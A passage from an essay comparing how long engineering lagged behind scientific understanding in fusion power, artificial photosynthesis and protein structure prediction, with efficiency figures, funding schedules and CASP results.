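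The highest triple products also lasted a few seconds at most, whereas a power plant has to run for hours. In May 2025 the German machine Wendelstein 7-X, a stellarator (a ring with twisted magnets), sustained a high triple product for 43 seconds. According to EUROfusion, JET had sustained comparable values for up to 60 seconds before it closed in 2023.

### Gain at the target and gain at the wall plug

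*Scientific gain* is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel, and breakeven is a scientific gain of 1. JET reached 0.63 in 1997. According to Wurzel and Hsu, NIF reached 1.5 in December 2022 and 4.13 in April 2025. In the 2022 experiment, 2.0 megajoules of laser light produced 3.1 megajoules of fusion energy.

*Wall-plug gain* divides the same fusion energy by the electricity that the whole facility draws from the grid. NIF's lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules for each shot, so the record shot of 8.6 megajoules had a wall-plug gain of only about 0.03. NIF's builders designed it for weapons research and had little reason to make it efficient, so the figure is weak evidence of what a laser power plant could do. But it shows that a shot with a gain of 4.13 can still use far more electricity than the fusion energy it releases.

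A power plant has to convert its heat into electricity and then feed some of that back to keep the plasma hot. Wurzel and Hsu define the *engineering gain* as the electricity sent to the grid divided by the electricity fed back:

engineering gain = (efficiency of making electricity) × (efficiency of heating) × (Q + 1) − 1

A plant that turns 40 per cent of its heat into electricity and has a 50 per cent efficient heating system would need a scientific gain of 4 just to power itself. With a gain of 20, it would send out 3.2 units of electricity for every unit it fed back. A laser plant with 10 per cent efficient lasers would need a gain of about 100 to match that. Wurzel and Hsu say practical plants will probably need gains of at least about 20 with magnets and 100 with lasers. NIF's record is short of the laser figure by a factor of 24.

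### Why a theory of stars was not a reactor design

The Sun is bright because it is huge, but it produces very little power for its size. Its centre releases a little under 300 watts per cubic metre, less than a resting human body does. Producing a gigawatt of heat at that rate would take a block of solar core more than 150 metres on each side, at 15 million °C and under enormous pressure. ITER's designers want 500 megawatts from about 830 cubic metres of plasma, some 2,000 times more per cubic metre than the Sun's core produces, so they need a plasma more than ten times hotter.

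Fusion reactors also need a different fuel from the Sun's. The Sun's main chain begins with two protons, and for them to join permanently, one has to turn into a neutron as they meet. This happens so rarely that a typical proton in the core waits billions of years, so no reactor could use the reaction. The US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) explains why engineers chose a mixture of deuterium and tritium instead. It needed at most a fifth of the temperature required by any other fuel under consideration, and at most a tenth of the product of density and confinement time.

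Using deuterium and tritium as fuel brought problems that stellar physics did not cover. Their fusion releases fast neutrons, which make the reactor's structure radioactive. Tritium is scarce in nature because it decays within years, so a plant has to breed its own from lithium. In the 1940s, physicists doing weapons work measured how readily deuterium and tritium fuse, and those measurements were more useful to reactor designers than Bethe's cycles. A fusion reactor is therefore partly a functional substitute for a star. It fuses light nuclei, as a star does, but uses a different fuel and a different means of holding it.

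Confining the fuel proved the hardest part. The Sun does it by gravity, which no machine of a useful size can imitate. Charged particles follow magnetic field lines, so magnets can hold a plasma away from the walls, but turbulence in a hot plasma carries heat outwards. Lawson's analysis showed how much confinement a reactor needed, but not how to achieve it. If we take 1955 as the design-theory date, theory took 16 years after Bethe and building took another 67, up to NIF's breakeven. That split understates how long theory took, because a tokamak designer also had to predict the energy confinement time, τ, which nobody could do in 1955.

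### High-confinement mode

In the 1970s researchers heated plasmas to 7 keV with beams of neutral atoms, but found that the hotter plasmas held their energy less well. EUROfusion's *This discovery made ITER possible* (2022) compares this to heating a room with the windows open. On 4 February 1982 a plasma in ASDEX, a German tokamak, switched within milliseconds to a state that held heat much better, according to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *When heat transport flips* (2026). Many fusion researchers thought the result was a measurement error. They now call the state *high-confinement mode*, or H-mode, and tokamaks everywhere use it.

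H-mode roughly doubles the confinement time, but it appears only when the heating power passes a threshold. For decades designers estimated that threshold from a formula fitted to past experiments:

P = 0.0488 × n^0.717 × B^0.803 × S^0.941

P is in megawatts, n is the density in units of 10²⁰ per cubic metre, B is the magnetic field in tesla, and S is the plasma's surface area in square metres. Nobody had derived the exponents from physics, so designers had limited reason to trust the formula for a machine unlike those it was based on.

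De Lucca, Ricci and colleagues derived a formula for the heating power at which a tokamak plasma switches from low to high confinement, in *Theory for the power threshold of the L-H transition in tokamaks* (2026). They simulated the edge of the plasma, and when they raised the heating by a factor of about 1.4, the confinement time doubled, then settled at about 1.5 times its starting value. In the simulation, turbulence at the edge drives a flow whose speed changes with depth, and that flow suppresses the turbulence. When they removed the flow's effect, the heat losses returned at once. When they reversed the magnetic field, the switch required much more power, as it does in experiments.

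The main advance in their formula is that its exponents come from theory, which gives a better reason to apply it to a new machine. Its overall constants still come from experiments, and it fits the measured thresholds only slightly better than the older formula, accounting for 87 per cent of the variation against 83 per cent. It puts the minimum for ITER at 43 megawatts, give or take 11, and ITER will have 73. For SPARC, a smaller tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts, it gives 26 megawatts, give or take 7, against a planned 25. Lee (2026), in *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma*, reported the work in November and noted that its value will depend on whether other groups find it useful.

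Fusion therefore has its own negative lag, where engineering came before the science. Tokamak operators knew how stars burn, but they found H-mode, the most important improvement to their machines, by accident. They had used it for 44 years before anyone could calculate its threshold in this way.

### Forecasts, with and without a budget

In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that somebody would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In January 1958 British scientists announced that ZETA had probably produced fusion in a hot plasma, and newspapers reported that limitless power was on its way. The scientists withdrew the claim within months, after tracing the neutrons they had detected to a minority of fast particles. The table above shows that ZETA's triple product was about three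 million times too small. The scientists could not have known how hard it would be to close that gap, because the study of hot plasmas had barely begun.

The 1976 plan was more careful. ERDA offered five schedules, which it called Logics, and tied each one to a level of funding.

| Schedule | Demonstration plant operates | Total cost from 1978 (1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| I: level research | possibly never | no total |
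| II: moderate growth | early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| III: aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV: accelerated | early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V: maximum effective effort | about 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Schedule II would have cost more in total than schedule III, because laboratories cost money every year they stay open. ERDA also treated the physics as uncertain. Under schedule III, it gave a date of 1995 if tokamak results were good and 2005 if they were disappointing. If the results were poor, it gave no date and planned to reassess in 1982.

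Schedule III required funding to rise from $159 million in 1976 to $755 million in 1982, but the program did not receive that money. Congress passed a law in 1980 to speed up fusion development, but the government never implemented it, and the budget fell through the 1980s and 1990s, as *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* recounts. The United States built TFTR, the first large machine in the plan, but took none of the major steps that were supposed to follow. By 1986, the Department of Energy's plan no longer explicitly included a prototype plant, as an advisory board to the department pointed out (ERAB 1986).

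Later forecasts also depended on funding. A federal committee, FPAC (1990), set out a plan for a demonstration plant by 2025 and a commercial one by 2040, if funding rose immediately. In 1995 a presidential panel called those dates reasonable if the money was available, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The department's plan at the time called for $366 million in 1996. That is about $150 million in 1978 dollars, a fifth of the amount planned for 1982 under schedule III. The 2025 date passed without a demonstration plant.

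### Hard physics or missing money

Many fusion researchers blame the delay on money. They can point out that the 1976 forecast depended on funding that never came, so it can't fairly be called wrong. The triple product rose as long as governments kept opening larger tokamaks, and stopped rising when they stopped. On this reading, there is still no fusion power plant 87 years after Bethe's paper because countries didn't want one enough, at least while oil and gas were cheap.

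An untested conditional forecast can't be counted as a success either, but the parts of the programme that did get money partly test it. TFTR started at the end of 1982, about a year and a half late. Its builders had aimed for breakeven, but its best scientific gain was 0.28. JET, which had a separate European budget, also fell short of breakeven. The triple product began to climb more slowly after 1978, when US fusion budgets were still near their peak.

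H-mode also complicates the funding argument. Under Schedule III, the government would have chosen the design of an ignition or prototype reactor in 1979 and finished it in 1985, but ASDEX's operators didn't discover H-mode until 1982. With full funding, engineers would have committed to a large reactor when they either still expected hotter plasmas to leak more or didn't yet understand how badly they leaked. They might have compensated by building it bigger, or built an expensive disappointment. But more money in the 1970s might also have led somebody to H-mode sooner.

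The two explanations are hard to separate because disappointing results make governments less willing to pay, and small budgets delay the experiments that would improve the results. Full funding seems likely to have brought breakeven years earlier, but unlikely to have produced a working power plant by 1998, since that schedule needed three new generations of machine to work nearly on time. The projections by ERDA and the 1990 committee of what fusion research could do with more money also helped make the case for providing it.

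The dispute matters less than it seems for predicting a date. Anyone in 1976 who wanted to forecast when fusion power would arrive had to predict the budget as well as the physics, and ERDA said that others would decide the budget.

### SPARC and ITER in late 2026

Commonwealth Fusion Systems' SPARC project tests what happens when money is less scarce. The company had raised $4 billion by August 2026, about 30 per cent of all capital raised by the fusion industry, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). It predicts that SPARC will produce 50 to 100 megawatts of fusion power with a gain above 10.

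SPARC can be much smaller than ITER because it has stronger magnets, made from superconductors that work at higher temperatures than older ones. The pressure that a magnetic field can hold grows with the square of the field's strength, and fusion power grows roughly with the square of the pressure, so doubling the field allows about sixteen times as much power per cubic metre. Physicists discovered these superconductors in 1986, too late for the planners of 1976, and manufacturers took decades more to produce them as long, reliable tape.

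In late August 2026 the company was finishing SPARC's assembly and expected to start operating it "in coming months", its head of content wrote in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026). It had tested 13 of the main magnets and found them nearly identical. It plans to begin with simple low-power plasmas and work up to breakeven, which Wurzel and Hsu list as a projection for 2027. The narrow margin that De Lucca and colleagues found for H-mode applies at SPARC's full field of 12.2 tesla. According to Shankland, SPARC could avoid relying on that margin by running at full field without H-mode or by using H-mode at a lower field. By De Lucca and colleagues' formula, cutting the field by a third would halve the heating power H-mode requires, though a weaker field can only confine plasma at a lower pressure.

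ITER is still under construction. Its current schedule, set in 2024, has research operation starting in 2034 and the use of deuterium–tritium fuel in 2039, a hundred years after Bethe's paper. The schedules for both ITER and SPARC have slipped since Wurzel and Hsu's first survey, so money has not made the dates reliable. Neither machine will generate electricity. Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans to do that with ARC, a 400-megawatt plant to be built in Virginia.

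## Photosynthesis: surpassed by another route, still not copied

Flight and fusion each have one obvious function for engineers to replicate, but a leaf has several. It uses light to separate electric charges, uses those charges to split water, builds sugar from carbon dioxide and replaces its own damaged parts. Engineers have had a practical way to get electricity from sunlight since 1954, but nobody has built a device that repairs itself as a leaf does. The lag therefore depends mostly on which function we choose to measure.

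### From light to sugar

*Solar energy conversion by photosystem II* (Shevela, Kern and colleagues, 2023) divides photosynthesis into light reactions, which store energy in two small molecules, and carbon fixation, which uses that energy. The light reactions have three steps.

The first is light capture, in which several hundred pigment molecules, mostly chlorophyll, absorb light and pass the energy to a reaction centre. There an electron jumps from one molecule to another within picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and leaves a positive charge behind. Plants have two kinds of reaction centre, photosystem II and photosystem I, and electrons pass through photosystem II first, despite its name.

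Water splitting comes next. The positive charge in photosystem II pulls an electron out of a nearby cluster of four manganese atoms and one calcium atom. After this has happened four times, the cluster takes four electrons from two water molecules and releases oxygen:

2H₂O → O₂ + 4H⁺ + 4e⁻

Taking all four electrons together avoids half-finished products that would attack the surrounding protein.

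In the third step, electron transport, a chain of carriers takes the electrons to photosystem I, where more light gives them enough energy to form a molecule called NADPH. Meanwhile, hydrogen ions build up on one side of a membrane, and as they flow back they drive an enzyme that makes ATP, the cell's general-purpose fuel. Each electron needs two photons (particles of light), and producing one oxygen molecule releases four electrons, so it takes at least eight photons. *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement* (Blankenship, Tiede and Barber, 2011) reports laboratory measurements of 9 to 10.

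Carbon fixation then uses the ATP and NADPH in a loop of reactions called the Calvin cycle. An enzyme called Rubisco attaches carbon dioxide to a five-carbon sugar, and other enzymes turn the result into new sugar and rebuild the starting molecule. Rubisco is slow, and it sometimes binds oxygen instead of carbon dioxide. Recovering from that can use up to a quarter of the energy a plant has stored.

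### When scientists understood it

Between 1937 and 1940, the British biochemist Robin Hill showed that chloroplasts, the parts of a plant cell that carry out photosynthesis, can release oxygen in light without fixing carbon dioxide (Govindjee and Gest, 2002). His work separated the light reactions from carbon fixation. By 1954 Melvin Calvin's group in California had worked out the carbon-fixing cycle by following radioactive carbon through it.

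The link between the two photosystems took a little longer to work out. In 1957 Robert Emerson found that far-red light and light of a shorter wavelength produced more photosynthesis together than the two did separately (Govindjee, Shevela and Björn, 2017, *Evolution of the Z-scheme of photosynthesis*). A single photosystem could not easily explain this. In 1960 Hill and Fay Bendall proposed two photosystems working in series, and by 1963 researchers regarded the idea as established.

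Biologists then had to work out the structure of the machinery. The first structure of a reaction centre dates to the early 1980s and came from a bacterium that does not split water, according to *Water oxidation in photosystem II* (Lubitz, Chrysina and Cox, 2019). A Berlin team published a structure of photosystem II in 2001, but X-rays had damaged the manganese cluster and its individual atoms could not be distinguished. Two Japanese groups resolved them in 2011.

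Even that did not settle how the cluster joins two oxygen atoms. *New Water Oxidation Mechanism in Photosystem II Resolves Major Experimental Controversies* (Pushkar, 2026) proposes that it joins a different pair from the one most researchers have studied. 1960 is still a reasonable principle date, because by then biologists could list the main stages of photosynthesis and say what each one passed to the next. A strict reader could say that nobody fully understands photosynthesis, just as nobody has a full theory of flapping flight.

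### Solar cells and electrolysers

In 1954 Bell Laboratories demonstrated a silicon solar cell that turned about 6 per cent of sunlight into electricity. Its inventors drew on semiconductor physics, including William Shockley's 1949 theory of the junction between two differently treated pieces of semiconductor, and did not need Hill's or Calvin's work on photosynthesis. In 1961, seven years after the demonstration, Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated the theoretical maximum efficiency of such a cell, which Blankenship and colleagues give as about 32 per cent for a single light-absorbing material.

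Electricity is hard to store, but a leaf stores its energy in chemical bonds. In 1972 the chemists Akira Fujishima and Kenichi Honda reported that a titanium dioxide electrode could split water using light. Titanium dioxide absorbs only ultraviolet light, a small part of sunlight, so the method was inefficient.

Later groups used semiconductors that absorb more of the spectrum. John Turner of the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory set a record for this kind of direct water splitting in 1998, and his laboratory reached 16.2 per cent efficiency in 2017 (Hicks, 2017, *Decades After Developing Technology, NREL Sets New Solar-to-Hydrogen Record*). Another group has since reached 19.3 per cent. Hydrogen Central's *Chinese scientists set new efficiency record for solar-to-hydrogen conversion* reported a record of 5.1 per cent in June 2025, evidently for a narrower class of device.

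Engineers can also keep the solar cell dry and connect it to an electrolyser, a device that splits water with an electric current. This has worked better. Martínez, Ohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Photovoltaic water electrolysis reaching 31.3% solar-to-H2 conversion efficiency under outdoor operating conditions*, used lenses to concentrate sunlight 226 times onto solar cells with four layers, each of which absorbs a different part of the spectrum. At its best, the module had these efficiencies:

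0.347 (solar cells) × 0.911 (electrolyser) × 0.994 (current that ends up as hydrogen) ≈ 0.31

The wiring mattered as much as the parts. With one electrolysis cell, the same solar cells would have reached an efficiency of only 15.7 per cent, because the electrolysis cell's voltage was far from the voltage at which the solar cells give most power. Connecting two electrolysis cells in series raised the expected efficiency to 30.6 per cent.

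A leaf also has two light absorbers in series, called photosystems, but they absorb much the same colours, and those in a faithful copy of a leaf would too. Blankenship and colleagues estimate that this overlap cuts the plant's efficiency nearly in half, compared with two photosystems that divided the spectrum between them.

### Sunlight to stored energy in a crop and a machine

Comparing a solar panel's efficiency at noon with a crop's over a year, as people often do, is unfair to the crop. The panel stores no energy, while the crop has to build itself, stay alive and get through the winter. Blankenship and colleagues made the comparison fairer by adding an electrolyser to the panel. Splitting water stores almost exactly as much energy per electron as photosynthesis, 1.23 electronvolts against 1.24.

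Their calculation for the machine starts with silicon panels that convert 18 per cent of full sunlight. Over a year, with the Sun at varying heights, the average is about 95 per cent of that. An electrolyser then turns 80 per cent of the electricity into hydrogen:

0.18 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 14 per cent

If the panels' voltage does not suit the electrolyser, the result falls to 10 or 11 per cent.

Only about half the energy in sunlight is at wavelengths that a plant's pigments can use. Thermodynamics and the two-photosystem design limit the efficiency of turning sunlight into glucose to about 12 per cent. Known losses, including the plant's own respiration, lower that limit to 4.6 per cent for most plants and 6.0 per cent for those, such as maize, that concentrate carbon dioxide around Rubisco. The two groups reach 3.5 and 4.3 per cent respectively when growing fastest. Over a whole year, crops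 seldom store more than 1 per cent of the solar energy, partly because they grow for only part of the year.

Blankenship and colleagues give the average sunlight at the Earth's surface as 170 watts per square metre, which is about 1,490 kilowatt-hours per square metre a year. A crop would store up to 15 of those kilowatt-hours, and the panels and electrolyser would store between 150 and 210.

Ordinary equipment has improved only modestly since 2011, and the big gain has been in research devices. *A Mind Map to Address the Next Generation of Artificial Photosynthesis Experiments* (2025) takes 20 per cent as the efficiency of a standard solar cell, which raises the result to 15 per cent. But *Hybrid photosynthesis-powering biocatalysts with solar energy captured by inorganic devices* (2017) puts large commercial electrolysers at 65 to 70 per cent efficiency, which gives a result of 12 or 13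 per cent.

| System | Sunlight counted | Share stored |
|---|---|---|
| Crop | All that falls on the plot in a year | about 1% at most |
| Crop | All that falls on it during rapid growth | 3.5 to 4.3% |
| Silicon panels and electrolyser, 2011 | All that falls on the panels in a year | 10 to 14% |
| The same with 20% panels | The same | 12 to 15%, if the voltages match |
| Martínez and colleagues' module, 2026 | The direct beam on the lenses during one day | 28.8% |

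The yearly figure for the crop and the figures for the machines measure stored energy as the heat the product would release if burned. Measured more strictly, by the electricity a fuel cell could recover, Martínez and colleagues' daily figure would be about 24 per cent. The daily figure also leaves out light scattered by clouds and haze, which lenses cannot focus, so the module would do worse over a year in a cloudy place. None of the figures includes the energy needed to make panels, fertiliser or farm machinery.

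Machines passed crops in stored energy long ago, and none of these adjustments could close the gap. But the machines in the table make hydrogen rather than food.

### Copying the leaf

In 2011 Daniel Nocera's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced an "artificial leaf", a silicon solar cell with a catalyst on each face. In water and sunlight, it gave off oxygen from one side and hydrogen from the other, without any wires. It stored about 2.5 per cent of the light's energy. Like a leaf, it was a single flat object that split water, but it had no chlorophyll and made no sugar.

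Nocera, by then at Harvard, and the biologist Pamela Silver added living bacteria in 2016. Cobalt catalysts split the water, and the bacteria used the hydrogen to grow on carbon dioxide. *Solar Air-to-Fuel Technologies for a Circular Carbon Economy* (2026) describes a system of this type, wired directly to a solar cell, that stored about 6.1 per cent of the energy in sunlight as bacterial biomass. That is several times the share a crop stores over a year, though the bacteria were given pure carbon dioxide and crops take theirs from the air. The bacteria supplied all the carbon-fixing machinery.

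Others have tried to build that machinery themselves. In 2016 Tobias Erb's group in Germany published the CETCH cycle, a designed alternative to the Calvin cycle that runs in a test tube on 17 enzymes from nine organisms. According to *Topological Analysis of the Carbon-Concentrating CETCH Cycle and a Photorespiratory Bypass*, each milligram of its core enzymes fixes 5 nanomoles of carbon dioxide a minute, compared with 1 to 3 for the natural cycle. It also needs 20 per cent less energy, but *Synthetic anaplerotic modules for the direct synthesis of complex molecules from CO2* describes it as inflexible because it has one dedicated output, whereas a cell can divert material from its natural cycles to whatever it needs.

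In 2020 researchers powered the cycle with light by putting it in cell-sized droplets with photosynthetic membranes from spinach, which made the ATP and NADPH when illuminated. *Accounts on Synthetic Cells* (2026) calls the result a chloroplast mimic but not yet a fully autonomous synthetic cell. The droplets combined an engineered carbon-fixing half with a borrowed light-driven half, the reverse of Nocera and Silver's system, which borrowed its carbon-fixing half from bacteria.

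In 2021, a Chinese team made starch, a chain of sugar units, from carbon dioxide without any cells. Their pathway has 11 core reactions and runs on hydrogen. UCAS's *Chinese scientists synthesize starch from CO2 in global first* gives its rate as 22 nanomoles of carbon dioxide a minute per milligram of catalyst, 8.5 times the rate of starch synthesis in maize. However, a rate per milligram of catalyst doesn't measure yield per hectare, and the team had to supply the catalysts, which maize makes for itself.

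Researchers have since put some designed chemistry back into living cells. *Design and implementation of aerobic and ambient CO2-reduction* (2025) reports a pathway in the bacterium *E. coli* that turned carbon dioxide at its normal level in air into formate, a one-carbon molecule, and supplied part of the carbon the bacteria needed to grow. In *Toward Solar-Powered Growth of Autotrophic Escherichia coli Using Photoelectrochemistry* (2026), a device with a light-absorbing area of 0.25 square centimetres made formate from carbon dioxide, and *E. coli* in the same vessel grew on it for 20 hours with no outside power. *Microbial CO2 bioconversion*, a review from October 2026, finds that most designed carbon-fixing pathways are still at the laboratory stage.

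Carbon chemistry without enzymes or cells has also progressed. Liu (2026), in *人造“叶片”模拟光合作用高效制甲醇*, reports that a Yale-led team built an artificial leaf that stores 0.8 per cent of sunlight as methanol, 32 times the previous record for a leaf that makes alcohol. Separate solar cells were again much more efficient. *Thermodynamic control of Cu-I nanotopologies enables solar-driven CO2-to-multicarbon conversion* (2026) reports that solar cells driving a copper catalyst stored 8.64 per cent of simulated sunlight in molecules with two or more carbon atoms. Artificial systems are therefore now more efficient than crops at making carbon compounds as well as hydrogen, although the compounds are much simpler than those a plant makes.

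### Four targets, four lags

With 1960 as the principle date throughout, the lag looks like this.

| Target | Clock stops | L |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1954: silicon solar cell | −6 years |
| Hydrogen | 1972: Fujishima and Honda split water with light | 12 years |
| Starch or sugar | 2021: starch from carbon dioxide without cells | 61 years |
| A leaf that feeds and repairs itself | Not yet | at least 66 years, unfinished |

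Each row is open to argument. Chemists had split water with electricity since 1800, so someone could have connected an electrolyser to a solar cell in 1954, which would have made the second lag negative too. The starch pathway does not absorb light. Solar panels could supply its hydrogen, but someone who wanted one device to do the whole job would not count sugar production as achieved.

The negative figure for electricity is the least informative of the four, because the solar cell is a substitute for photosynthesis rather than a copy of it. The lag becomes +17 years if measured from Hill's first experiments in 1937, and +5 if measured from Shockley's theory of the junction, which Bell's engineers actually used.

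Engineers did not replicate the steps of photosynthesis in the order biologists explained them. Calvin's group had mapped carbon fixation by 1954, but the CETCH cycle came 62 years later. In 2026 researchers still disputed how photosystem II makes oxygen, though electrolysers had been making it from water for more than two centuries. The difficulty of each task seems to have mattered more than how well anyone understood the plant. Metal electrodes can split water into two simple gases, while making sugar takes a long series of reactions, each of which has to produce the right molecule for the next.

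A forecaster asked in 1960 when machines would do what leaves do could have defended either "they already can" or "not this century", depending on how they interpreted the question.

### Why there is still no artificial leaf

Natural photosynthesis depends on constant repair. Reactive oxygen limits the life of photosystem II to about 30 minutes in normal light, according to Lubitz and colleagues, and the cell then replaces the damaged protein so that the complex can function again. Johnson and Pakrasi (2022), in *Advances in the Understanding of the Lifecycle of Photosystem II*, describe a continuous cycle of synthesis, damage and repair that biologists are still investigating. A copy without the repair process would therefore soon fail.

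Engineers have mostly made parts that last rather than parts that repair themselves. Martínez and colleagues cite useful lives of 40,000 to 60,000 hours for commercial-type electrolysis cells, or roughly nine to fourteen years of daylight. Devices that more closely resemble a leaf wear out far sooner. *New Study Unveils High-Performance Dye-Sensitized Electrode for Artificial Photosynthesis*, from the South Korean university UNIST, reports that its electrodes stayed stable for 30 hours when splitting water and 150 hours when making hydrogen peroxide. Some cobalt catalysts can repair themselves to a limited extent by redepositing as they dissolve, but this doesn't repair the rest of the device.

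Selectivity, or getting only the intended product, is a separate problem. Making one molecule of carbon monoxide from carbon dioxide takes two electrons, while methanol takes six and ethanol twelve, and at each stage the reaction can stop early or form a different product. *Steering from C1 to C2 Products from the Photocatalytic CO2 Conversion* (2026) says that low yields and poor control over the product still hold back light-driven catalysts that make larger molecules. Enzymes have that control, so the starch team and the builders of hybrids rely on them. But outside a cell, nothing replaces an enzyme when it breaks down.

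All of this has to be extremely cheap, because sunlight is spread so thin. *A Mind Map* calculates that a 10 per cent efficient device in a sunny place would make 4.6 kilograms of hydrogen per square metre a year. Martínez and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency forecast that hydrogen from renewable power will eventually cost $1.60 to $4.00 a kilogram. At those prices, a year's hydrogen from one square metre would sell for between $7 and $18, which would have to cover the light absorber, the catalysts, the gas collection and the land.

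*Designing Microbe–Semiconductor Interfaces for Semibiological Photosynthesis* (2026) estimates that devices with light-absorbing electrodes often need an efficiency of nearly 25 per cent to compete, while simpler panels coated with catalyst powder might need only 5 to 10 per cent. A Japanese team ran 100 square metres of such panels for several months, but their efficiency peaked at 0.76 per cent.

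An artificial leaf also has to compete with solar panels as a source of energy and with crops as a source of sugar. Panels are already more efficient, and plants already assemble and repair themselves from air, water and a little fertiliser. A company investing in either product has little reason to wait for a machine that does both, so some of the 66 years may be due to weak demand as well as difficult chemistry.

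## Protein folding: prediction without a full account of the process

Rubisco, the photosystems and the other enzymes in a leaf depend on proteins. Each protein begins as a loose chain of amino acids, small molecules of about twenty kinds, and has to fold into a particular shape before it works. Most small proteins fold within milliseconds to seconds. Since 2020 a computer program has been able to predict the final shape of most of them, but biologists still can't explain in general how a chain reaches that shape.

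*How Do Proteins Fold?* (Bustamante, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) divides the protein folding problem into three questions: how the order of the amino acids determines the shape, what steps the chain goes through, and whether anyone can predict the shape from the order. Biologists answered part of the first question about sixty years before engineers could answer the third, and the second is still open.

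### From Anfinsen to the energy landscape

In 1961 the American biochemist Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues published experiments on ribonuclease, an enzyme with four sulphur bonds that tie distant parts of its chain together. They used chemicals to unfold the enzyme and break the bonds. When they removed the chemicals, the chain refolded and the enzyme worked again. The eight amino acids that form these bonds can pair in 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105 ways, only one of which is right, so the recovery was unlikely to be luck. No other part of the cell was there to guide the chain, so the order of its amino acids had to be enough to determine its shape.

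Anfinsen proposed that a protein settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, roughly the most stable shape available in its surroundings. The best-known statement of this *thermodynamic hypothesis* came later, in *Principles that Govern the Folding of Protein Chains* (Anfinsen, 1973). Anfinsen acknowledged there that others had noticed since the 1930s that unfolding could be reversible. The principle could be dated to 1961 or 1973. The earlier year seems fairer, because the evidence was already in print by then.

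The hypothesis explains where a chain ends up but not how it gets there so fast. The molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal raised this difficulty in 1968 and again in a 1969 talk, *How to Fold Graciously*. Suppose each amino acid in a chain of 100 can take about ten positions, and the chain tries 10¹³ shapes a second. The University of Notre Dame's *The Levinthal Paradox* works out how long it would take to try them all:

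10¹⁰⁰ shapes ÷ 10¹³ shapes per second = 10⁸⁷ seconds

Levinthal concluded that proteins don't find their folded shape by searching at random, because the search would take far longer than the age of the universe, which is about 10¹⁰ years. Estimates of the search time depend heavily on how many positions each amino acid is assumed to have. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) gives a figure of 10⁵² years, but even three positions for each amino acid would mean a search of about 10²⁷ years.

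Even a little guidance can greatly reduce the number of shapes a chain must try before it folds. If each amino acid could find its position independently and then stay there, a chain of 100 would need about 1,000 trials instead of 10¹⁰⁰. Real amino acids can't settle independently, but theorists in the 1980s and 1990s developed a less extreme version of this idea, in which folding is movement over an *energy landscape* shaped like a rough funnel. The funnel is wide at the top, where the chain has many loose, high-energy shapes, and narrow at the bottom, where it has one stable shape. The chain can take many different routes, and most steps that lower its energy also bring it closer to the stable shape.

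A rival account holds that proteins fold in a fixed order, in units of about 20 to 30 amino acids called *foldons*. Experimenters can test this by letting a protein swap one form of hydrogen for another as it folds, because parts that have already folded swap more slowly. In cytochrome c and ribonuclease H, the same stages appeared in the same order. But these experiments average over huge numbers of molecules, so Bustamante and colleagues consider the dispute unresolved. *Emergence* (2025), a review of how complex behaviour arises in several sciences, reports the more generous view that statistical mechanics has largely explained folding dynamics, at least qualitatively. Both assessments can be right, because theorists can explain why folding is fast but can't work out the route a new sequence will take.

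### Blind tests of prediction

In the early 1990s several groups believed they were close to deducing a protein's shape from its sequence. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) reports that some of them had "predicted" structures they already knew. In 1994 John Moult of the University of Maryland and others set up a fairer test, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Every two years, the organisers give out the sequences of proteins whose structures nobody has published. Teams submit predictions, and assessors compare them with the experimental results without knowing which team made which prediction.

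The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted chain over the real one and find the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) They then take the average:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

A prediction with 50, 75, 95 and 100 per cent of its amino acids within those distances would score 80. Lupas and colleagues, who helped assess the 2020 contest, say that a prediction scoring near 20 is largely random, one near 50 has the overall arrangement right, and one above 95 is as good as an experimental result.

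Predictions in the first contest were essentially random unless researchers already knew the structure of a related protein. Predictions improved over the next few contests, but overall progress nearly stopped from about 2002 to 2016. The table gives median scores. The hardest targets were proteins with no recognisable relative among the known structures.

| Contest | Best method | Hardest targets | All targets |
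|---|---|---|---|
| CASP12, 2016 | Several academic groups | about 40 | not given |
| CASP13, 2018 | AlphaFold | 58.9 | 68.5 |
| CASP14, 2020 | AlphaFold 2 | 87 | 92.4 |

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, developed AlphaFold and its successor, AlphaFold 2. Anyone who in 2016 had extended the previous decade's trend would have failed to predict what happened by 2020. Fusion forecasters had the opposite problem, because their trend rose steeply and then stopped rising.

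The 2020 results were so good that one assessor said the unnamed team had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas and colleagues could check using a protein in a cell membrane. They had spent almost ten years failing to turn its X-ray data into a structure, so there was no answer for anyone to copy. AlphaFold 2's prediction was accurate enough to let them solve the structure.

Scores for single proteins have hardly risen since 2022. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) attributes this mostly to uncertainty in the experimental structures, which leaves little room for a better match. The 2026 contest concentrated on what the programs still did badly, including antibodies attached to their targets, RNA, and proteins that switch between shapes, according to its organisers (CASP, 2026). A team from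 Nankai University and the supercomputer centre in Tianjin came first for single proteins by running several prediction programs and selecting among their results, Xinhua reported on 30 November.

### What went into AlphaFold 2

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network that takes as input the protein's own sequence, the sequences of related proteins from other organisms and, where they exist, the known structures of a few relatives.

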